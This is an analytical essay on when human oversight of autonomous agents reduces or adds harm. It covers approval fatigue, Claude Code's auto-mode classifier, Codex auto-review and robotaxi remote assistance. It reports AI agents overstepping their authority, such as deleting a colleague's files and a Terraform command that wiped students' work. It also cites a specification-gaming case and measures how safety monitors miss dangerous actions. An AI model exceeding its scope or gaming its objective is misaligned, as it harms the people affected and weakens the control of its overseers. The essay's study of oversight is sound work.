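# Humans in the loop with autonomous agents: when human control reduces harm to others and when it adds to it

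## The case for a human in the loop, and a simple test of it

Under human-in-the-loop control, a machine prepares a decision and a person must approve, answer or decide before the machine acts. This is the usual response to the fear that an automated system will hurt someone. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that more than forty US government policies require human involvement in decisions made with algorithms. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave acts; and to machine learning, where the person's corrections become training data. Someone who supervises an AI agent today may be doing all three at once.

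Having a human in the loop may or may not make people safer. The person can stop a harmful action, but can also miss it, block a good one, or keep everybody waiting.

### The terms

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. One example is a delivery robot, a knee-high box on wheels that carries groceries along the pavement to customers. Its software picks the route and decides when to cross each street. If the company requires an employee to look through the robot's camera and approve every crossing, the employee is a human in the loop. If the robot crosses by itself while the employee watches the video and can press a stop button, the employee is a human on the loop. An override is a human decision that replaces the system's own, as when the employee halts a robot that was about to cross or sends across one that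 would have waited.

In the example, the company is the operator, the customer is the user, and everyone else on the street is a bystander. Suppose the employee stops the robot halfway over a crossing and a man in a wheelchair has to go around it, into traffic. The decision puts him in danger, though he had no part in it. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality.

These terms overlap more than their definitions suggest. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can change or approve an individual decision as "in the loop", including many people whom other writers would place "on the loop", and they deliberately do not require that the person do it well. Whether a human is in the loop also depends largely on how the system's task is defined. A modern lift has no human operator if its task is to travel to a given floor, but every passenger is an operator if the task includes choosing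 the floor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a more distant position, "over the loop", for someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A supervisor in this position can oversee large numbers of actions but learns late about harm to any one person.

### Why people want a person in charge

A person often knows things about a situation that the system has no data on. A program that estimates surgical risk may assume that the hospital can give a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct for that, as Crootof and colleagues point out. People also catch plain mistakes. Michigan once used a computer system to accuse claimants of unemployment fraud with nobody checking. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. The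 two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44 per cent is still a dreadful error rate, but the lower rate with human review is what its supporters would predict.

Testing an agent in advance cannot entirely replace having somebody or something judge its actions while it runs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers build agents to handle tasks nobody has spelled out, so nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions, or all the failures, beforehand.

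Human control also leaves someone responsible. A person who loses a job or a limb because of a human's decision can demand reasons from whoever made it and, if the reasons are bad, sue them, dismiss them or vote them out. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) lists safety, precision, responsibility and dignity as the usual grounds for human control of weapons, and these apply to civilian systems with little change. The dignity argument holds that a machine that decides a person's fate treats that person as an object. This objection applies even if a human would decide no better.

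The strongest argument for a human in the loop is that a system can pursue exactly the objective its designers wrote down and still do damage, because the objective was wrong. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm whose task was to land a simulated aircraft on a carrier with as little force as possible. It found that an enormous force overflowed the program's memory and registered as a tiny one, so it smashed the plane into the deck and earned a perfect score. An automatic check built on the same score would have passed every one of those landings. Any human observer would have known something was wrong, because people know what a landing is for. An independent judge is more valuable the more capable the agent is and the less certain its goals are, especially when the action is irreversible. Pausing for approval can also help by giving people time to notice a pattern before the system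 has repeated it many times.

### How a person can make things worse

The classic account of the trouble with this picture is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist, looked at industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in which a computer ran normal operations and a person stood by for abnormal ones. She observed that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which tends to be the hard part.

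The operator is badly placed to take over. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert controller who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. Yet operators are called to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. They also don't know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone summoned by an alarm has no time to do that.

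Laboratory studies of vigilance had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Managers may order the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and better than the operator, yet expects the operator to check those decisions in real time, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

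None of this is a case for removing people. Bainbridge thought that humans who are free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and recommended regular practice at the controls or on a simulator. The last irony Bainbridge lists is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the most spending on that person's training. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and not building the plant if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

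A second line of research studies people who pay attention and still make mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises cockpit research from 1999 in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also cites dermatologists whose accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer. More accurate machines can make this bias worse. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which recruiters with a roughly 75 per cent accurate AI outperformed those whose AI was about 85 per cent accurate, because they kept checking.

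Mitchell and colleagues apply both bodies of work to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users approve one request after another until they stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue, and they also lose practice at the underlying task. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. That is a fair reply, but much of the evidence for lasting mental decline comes from self-reports and from studies of tasks such as essay writing, so it applies less to people who supervise agents for a living.

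Besides failing to help, a human reviewer can do damage by blocking or reversing a correct action, which is called a false stop, or by causing delay. Crootof and colleagues warn of hybrid systems in which a slow human holds up a fast machine and human bias undoes the machine's consistency. In US Army simulations reported by Smithsonian Magazine, people interrupted their robots' decisions so often that their units lost to units with less human involvement.

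The least visible effect comes from how designers respond. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) examines software that can easily undo an agent's mistakes, and argues that it gives developers a reason to put less effort into preventing them. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take more risks because others shield them from the consequences. The developer gets speed and fewer interruptions, while the burden of repairs falls on someone else. A human approver can have the same effect. A team that expects the reviewer to catch bad actions may ship with looser limits or skip building an automatic check. This is an argument by analogy, and it does not measure how much developers actually relax. There has been a decades-long dispute over the evidence for the safety-engineering version of the effect, in which drivers with better brakes take more risks.

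Mitchell and colleagues describe another way to reach the same result. If developers train an agent on approvals from tired users, training favours confident summaries and easily skimmed plans rather than sound plans. Davidovic finds something similar in weapons testing. When testers see operators distrust a correct recommendation, they change the display until the operators accept it. Each change may be sensible, but together the changes mean that designers have arranged the person's agreement in advance.

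The chance to shift blame adds to the designers' temptation. Crootof and colleagues use the terms "liability sponge" and "moral crumple zone", taken from Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang, for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds this pattern in present-day AI, where providers disclaim responsibility for harm further down the line and "human-in-the-loop" moves the liability to users and contractors. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that such set-ups often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns courts against scapegoating. *Humans Outside the Loop* would shift liability to the people who made the choices behind the product. If the law leaves liability with the reviewer, the company that could have prevented the accident has less reason to try,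 and the responsibility argument then counts against putting a human in the loop.

Fixing the safety problem sometimes means giving up some of the overseer's responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes this dilemma for people who oversee drones. Software that restricts what the overseer may do can prevent crashes, but it also weakens the link between the overseer's choices and the outcome, and that link was a large part of the reason for having an overseer.

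Defenders of human control accept much of this but set out conditions for it to work. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each step in a long chain of actions, and proposes placing checkpoints according to risk and reversibility. Singapore's government framework for AI agents is similar. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it keeps human approval for chosen actions, acknowledges human fatigue and bias, and adds automatic monitoring. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider human oversight essential in some safety-critical uses, but they too call a human in the loop "often impractical".

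### A test in one line

Both sides, then, are making claims about quantities. As Davidovic says, whether a system works better with a human in it is a factual question, and if it works worse with one, safety cannot be the reason to keep the human. A small formula shows which facts we would need to answer it.

When an agent acts alone, each of its actions has a chance p0 of being harmful, and each harmful action does harm H. The expected harm per action is therefore p0 × H.

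Now add a reviewer. The chance that the agent proposes a harmful action becomes p1, which equals p0 if nothing else has changed and exceeds it if the designers have relaxed. The reviewer stops a share d of the harmful actions, the catch rate, so the harm that still gets through is (1 − d) × p1 × H. Of the harmless actions, which make up a share 1 − p1 of the total, the reviewer wrongly blocks a share f, the false-stop rate, and each false stop does harm C. Every action also has to wait, at a cost w. Subtract the harm without the reviewer from the harm with one:

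**Change in expected harm per action = [(1 − d)·p1 − p0]·H + (1 − p1)·f·C + w**

A positive result means that the human adds harm, and a negative one that the human reduces it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one action in a hundred is harmful (p0 = 0.01) and the reviewer blocks one in a hundred harmless actions (f = 0.01). A harmful action does 100 units of harm, blocking a harmless one does 5, and waiting for review does 0.2 per action.

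| Reviewer | p1 | d | Harmful actions | False stops | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.20 | **+0.10** |
| Attentive | 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.05 | +0.20 | **−0.35** |
| Attentive, but designers have relaxed safeguards | 0.03 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.20 | **+0.45** |

The inattentive reviewer prevents some accidents, but too few to justify the delay and the false stops. The attentive reviewer prevents more than enough to justify them. In the last row, the same attentive reviewer still stops six in ten harmful actions, but the system is more dangerous than the agent was alone, because 12 harmful actions per thousand get through instead of 10.

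With unchanged safeguards, the reviewer in this example breaks even at a catch rate of about 25 per cent. If weaker safeguards lead the agent to propose three times as many harmful actions, the break-even rate rises to about 75 per cent. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, the benefit disappears when p1 reaches about 0.019, slightly less than double its starting value.

The agent's own reliability matters just as much. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, with or without the reviewer, even a reviewer who catches every harmful action increases harm by about 0.15 per action, because there is too little harm to prevent. If the reviewer sees only a risky class of actions, one in ten of them harmful, even the inattentive reviewer with the 15 per cent catch rate reduces harm by about 1.3 per action. This arithmetic supports the Singapore advice to save human approval for dangerous or irreversible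 steps.

The harm from false stops can also outweigh the reviewer's benefit. The example sets the harm from each one, C, at 5, which is about right for a late grocery delivery. But if the system was avoiding a collision, reversing its action may cause the accident the reviewer was there to prevent. If C is 100, the attentive reviewer goes from a benefit of 0.35 to a loss of about 0.59, even though they still wrongly block only one harmless action in a hundred.

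The formula is crude in important ways. It treats the catch rate, d, as fixed, although research on vigilance and automation bias suggests that d falls as the agent improves and harmful actions become rarer. It uses averages, so a very rare catastrophe counts only if someone has estimated it realistically, and nobody knows p0 for a hazard like a mistaken goal. It also leaves out dignity and legitimacy. Someone may reasonably want a human judge even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate, but that is a different argument from safety.

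Some of the terms are also easier to measure than others. An operator can estimate d by planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewer stops, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and can estimate f by rechecking blocked actions. The gap between p0 and p1 is much harder to estimate because it requires a comparison with the system the designers would have built if they had expected no reviewer.

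### Who bears each term

The total can hide a transfer of burdens from one group to another. With the delivery robot, the harm H of a bad crossing falls mostly on bystanders whom the robot hits or forces off the kerb. The harm C of a false stop falls on the user, whose shopping is late, unless the robot stops where it blocks someone's way. The burden of waiting, w, is split. The operator pays the employee's wages, the user waits, and if the robot waits in the middle of a crossing, everyone behind it waits too.

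The inattentive reviewer's total was +0.10. If bystanders bear all of H and nothing else, the reviewer leaves them better off by 0.15 per action, while the operator and the user together lose 0.25. A city council might well accept that trade. But if the robot waits on the crossing, bystanders also bear the 0.20 from waiting, and they end up 0.05 worse off than they would be without the reviewer, whom the company hired to protect them.

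With relaxed safeguards, the result is no longer ambiguous. Bystanders lose 0.20 per action from the extra accidents alone, even if false stops and waiting harm nobody. The operator saves what the missing safeguards would have cost. The formula leaves out this saving because it counts only harm, but the operator who benefits also decides how many reviewers to hire, how long each of them gets to look, and which automatic checks to leave out.

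## Developers approving a coding agent's commands

The most direct measurements of how much a human approver catches come from software development. A coding agent is an AI system that does programming tasks by reading and editing a developer's files and running commands on the developer's computer. Nearly all of these commands are harmless, but one can erase a database or publish a password, often harming customers, students or colleagues who never chose to use an agent. The standard protection was to make the developer decide whether to approve each risky command. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered software that makes most of these decisions instead, and published figures to justify the change.

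### What the approver has to go on

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a permission mode determines which actions need a person's consent. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which the agent can freely read files in its working folder but must stop before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or reach the network. The developer reads the proposed command and allows or refuses it, and can also turn off future prompts for commands of that kind. A command that needs approval doesn't run until the developer answers, so the developer is in the loop in the strict sense.

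An approval prompt shows the command, but the developer has to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script. Approving it authorises any code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the request was too opaque for the user to judge (a few reports fall into both groups).

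An expert's approval can fail to prevent harm when the agent's request leaves out a crucial fact, as happened in February 2026 to Alexey Grigorev. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering, and teaches Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud servers according to a file recording what exists. As Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), he had moved to a new laptop without that file, and Claude Code began building a duplicate of everything. He noticed the long list of new servers and stopped it. The agent then began deleting the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over the old file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder, so the record now described the live course platform. The agent next proposed deleting everything in the record with one command, as a cleaner alternative to removing items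 one at a time. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and let it run. The command deleted two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a hidden copy and restored it about 24 hours later.

In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev explained that he had turned the permission prompts off. But he knew of the agent's proposal and agreed to it, and a prompt would have shown him the same short command. Earlier that evening, he had noticed an error when it was visible on the screen. He had also rejected the agent's advice to keep his new project separate from the course platform, because combining them would save perhaps five or ten dollars a month. That decision exposed the students' work to the command.

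### Handing approval to a classifier

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, judges risky actions in place of the developer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without approval. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without approval, because the developer can review and reverse them later. All other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier.

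The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a fast yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. The second is slower and runs only if the first flags an action, to reason about whether the user authorised it. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot sway the decision towards approval. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. The developer is on the loop except after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, when they are brought back to decide.

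OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the change with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it needs no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7. The agent found another way forward in 4 of the 7 refused cases, which left 3 for a person to answer.

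In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans. By December, it was the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code, although a few actions, such as deleting critical system folders, still trigger an approval prompt.

### Approval fatigue in practice

Anthropic justified the change partly by how users answered prompts. In March it reported that they accepted 93 per cent of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97 per cent by August, but that the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work.

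Those approval rates do not prove carelessness. If 97 commands in a hundred are fine, an attentive reviewer will approve 97, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which is not subject to fatigue, approves about 99 per cent of what reaches it. The rejected plans are better evidence that people engage when they can understand what they are reviewing, though a developer may reject a plan for reasons of taste that have little to do with danger.

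Many developers avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands skip approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". In a small usability study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button to make prompts go away. Prompts that interrupt too often can lead developers to switch them off, which leaves them less protected than a weaker check that stays on.

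*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approvals to habit and delivery pressure as well as fatigue, and cautions against reading them as growing trust. Usage data reported in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* show that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be a sensible use of limited attention.

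Developers who carefully read the code their agents write often still approve the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully read most or all of their agents' code. The habit was more common among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who did not (43 per cent). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

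A third of respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and this group is the most worrying for third parties. They reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, but they give little reason to assume that people review more carefully when others are at risk.

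### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people approve, which a survey cannot do, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

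The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The published totals are enough to reconstruct every combination:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue explains this decline but not the low starting rate. Even near the start, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions or more breaks would leave most of the problem in place.

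The second column of the table shows what a person would add if every command had to pass both the classifier and a human. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which would raise the catch rate from 89.0 per cent to 89.6 per cent (943 out of 1,053). If human and machine errors were unrelated, the testers would be expected to catch 13.6 per cent of the missed commands, or about 16. A shortfall that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. The most likely explanation is that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

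Under the previous section's formula and invented numbers, with one action in a hundred harmful, a human placed behind the classifier would prevent about 0.006 units of harm per action, while waiting and false stops would cause a loss of about 0.25 units. Reversing the order, so that developers could overrule the classifier's blocks, would not help either. If they answered as the testers did, they would let 800 of the 937 blocked commands run. Real developers might do better, since a notice that a command has been blocked gives them a reason to look.

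### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants people to run it unattended for long periods. It reports that team and enterprise users of auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for a project. This commercial interest does not make the count of 143 wrong, but the company also designed the test and chose what to publish. The published figures for this experiment omit how often the testers or the classifier wrongly stopped a command.

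The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so approving commands without checking them was almost rational. A developer who understands a project may recognise that a folder holds the only copy of something, and one who would have to explain the loss to customers has a reason to check. Knowing that they were being evaluated, however, may have made the testers more careful. On balance, a careful developer working on a live system probably catches more than 13.6 per cent, but the experiment cannot show how much more.

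In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) responded to the announcement. He accepted that constant confirmation prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He asked for more independent verification of the company's wider security claims, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

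In May and June 2026, Anthropic also collected real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm meant damage at least as serious as deleting rows from a live company database. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions in auto mode. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level tested.

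Here the developers were working in their own projects and the losses were real. But they chose their own mode, and that choice alone could produce the gap. Anthropic advises people to review risky production changes themselves. Developers who follow that advice will use manual approval for work in which a mistake does serious damage, so the manual group will look worse even if review helps.

A second difficulty is that the sample contains only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto-mode sessions for milder reasons, the share with severe harm falls without any gain in safety. Auto mode also sets aside users' broadest allow-rules, which in manual mode let commands run without review, and part of its advantage may come from this change rather than from who approves commands. The production figures fit the experiment, but they are much weaker evidence that the classifier caused the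 improvement.

### When nobody has stated the rule

The March post reported less favourable results from Anthropic's test of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic had collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. People therefore did stop some of these actions, which one would not expect from the table of testers.

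In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request), for example, may or may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

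Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, then tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, each with a clear goal but unclear limits. They compared 253 resulting actions with an answer key and found that auto mode let through 81 per cent of those that exceeded the user's authority. One reason was that 37 per cent of all the actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Even among the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it missed 70 per cent of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 32 per cent of those that did not.

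Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because their benchmark, AmPermBench, consists entirely of deliberately ambiguous tasks, which are less common in ordinary use. Still, people do give vague instructions, and agents tend to fill the gaps themselves. In a related benchmark, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), 56 to 68 per cent of runs overstepped at least one boundary.

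In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the AmPermBench tasks in November with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker missed 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93 per cent and Qwen Code's missed 80 per cent. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions, of which the checker missed 13. In two repeat runs on the same actions, it missed 10 and 16.

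The explanation is that the requests left out rules the agent was expected to follow. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent also deletes a colleague's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, and a reviewer cannot enforce a rule that only the user knows.

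A stronger model therefore helped little. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions as before. Claude Code's misses dropped from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to give verdicts and the product blocks an action when it receives none. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false stops rose from 23 to 134.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request specifying which files, jobs or services the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, misses fell to 8 per cent for Claude Code, 20 per cent for Qwen Code and between 20 and 26 per cent for Codex, and false stops fell to 3 per cent or less. When the agents ran the tasks again from the start with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a busy user's instructions may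 not be.

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% (on 10,000 ordinary actions) |
| Anthropic, August: 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, April: ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier judged | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, November: ambiguous tasks | 54% | 37% |
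| Yang and colleagues, November: same actions, rule stated | 8% | 2% |

The rows cover different versions and different kinds of action, so they do not form a trend. They do show that the classifier is good at recognising commands that almost nobody would want, but poor at guessing what a particular user wanted. Approval prompts ask a person to judge both. A human approver might know what the user wanted, which is the classic argument for having one. But Yang and colleagues did not test people on the same actions, and the prompt may leave out information they would need. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a user who would recognise a colleague's job by name could still approve cancelling it. Users' knowledge is more useful when they state it in their instructions at the start than when they have to apply it late in a long series of prompts.

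### When people do check

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026), a laboratory study, found many failures even among people who were trying. Each of the 36 participants worked on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code on two of the tasks. On two others, it made an error that caused an automatic check to fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. On the remaining two, it planted a silent defect, an error that passed the check. Participants knew that passing the check meant only that the basics worked.

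The developers did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 usable cases, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Much of that checking could not have found the fault. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to check its work would reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault. In five of those, they saw the evidence but missed the defect, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

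A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came right after a task with a failed check, but only 1 in 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If larger studies find the same pattern, human approval may be a weaker safeguard for reliable agents, because one success may be enough to restore unearned trust.

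Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Practice with feedback may also have helped. Participants saw their results after the first round, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in that round to 51 per cent in the second. They checked no more often in the second round, but their checks were better aimed.

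The tasks were small and artificial, and the share of defects fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across them, so the average of 39 per cent is little guide to other work. It is also not comparable with the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment, because reviewing finished code is a different job from approving a command. The study is useful because it shows that effort and confidence are poor substitutes for knowing what to test. An employer who sees developers reading, running and questioning an agent's work cannot infer that they would catch a serious mistake.

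### Production changes

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, even though people caught one dangerous command in seven in its own results. This can look inconsistent, because it relies on human review where a missed command would do the most damage.

Part of the answer is that such changes are few and a large share of them are risky. The previous section's arithmetic showed that for such actions even an inattentive reviewer is better than none. Whether a reviewer is worth adding to a classifier depends on how much the classifier misses. With the same invented costs and one action in ten harmful, if the classifier misses 11 per cent of harmful actions, as with the clearly dangerous commands, the reviewer must catch about a fifth of the harmful actions it misses to justify the delay.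 Anthropic's testers caught a twentieth. If the classifier misses 54 per cent, as with the ambiguous tasks, catching a twentieth is just enough. Human review is therefore most useful when the instructions are vague and the stakes are high, provided that the reviewer can find out what the command will affect.

Developers can improve those odds by having something concrete to inspect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who routinely read a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings, and access to secrets or private data. This is a correlation, and careful developers may simply be more likely both to read the comparison and to refuse risky actions.

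Grigorev changed his routine along similar lines after losing the course platform. His agent now produces a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection for the database and set up backups that Terraform does not control, and a nightly test restores a copy. These safeguards should preserve his students' work if he approves the wrong command again.

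## Robotaxis that ask a remote human for help

A driverless taxi that stops to wait for an answer can hold up a whole street, including any ambulance on it, whereas a coding agent waiting for approval usually holds up only the developer. Robotaxi companies employ people at distant centres to advise a car when its software asks for help, a service the industry calls remote assistance. Unlike the safety drivers who ride inside test cars, these people usually cannot brake or steer. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, uses remote assistance throughout its fleet. In the winter of 2025–26, one of its remote workers gave a car in Austin a wrong answer, and a surge of requests in San Francisco left other cars waiting too long for answers.

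### What the car asks and who decides

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote assistants. Nearly all replied that these people only advise and that the vehicle's software does the driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, explained that Aurora's driverless trucks should stay safe even if nobody answers their requests, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Tesla, by contrast, lets its staff take control of a stuck car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

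Waymo described its usual procedure in a letter to Markey. When the car's software finds a situation ambiguous, it sends a request, sometimes even though it could confidently continue alone. The request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others ask for a path around an obstacle, and Waymo gives agents different tools for different questions. The agent answers within seconds and returns to a pool to take a request from another car. Nobody watches a particular car between requests, so the agent has to understand an unfamiliar street quickly. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see the action its software intends to take.

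Waymo's software makes the final decision on whether to follow a remote agent's suggestion. In one example from Waymo, an agent suggested a route that a cyclist was about to enter. The car waited until the road was clear, and the agent then suggested that it rejoin traffic. Waymo's agents cannot drive the car remotely. The company has built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

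According to Waymo, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before a remote agent replies, so the agent's help is optional for these requests. For certain others, the car stays where it is until someone answers. In those cases the agent is a human in the loop in the strict sense, even though the software can reject the agent's advice.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gives more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, or for every 34 rides in an average hour. Roughly half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The team that deals with collisions and emergency services is entirely in the United States.

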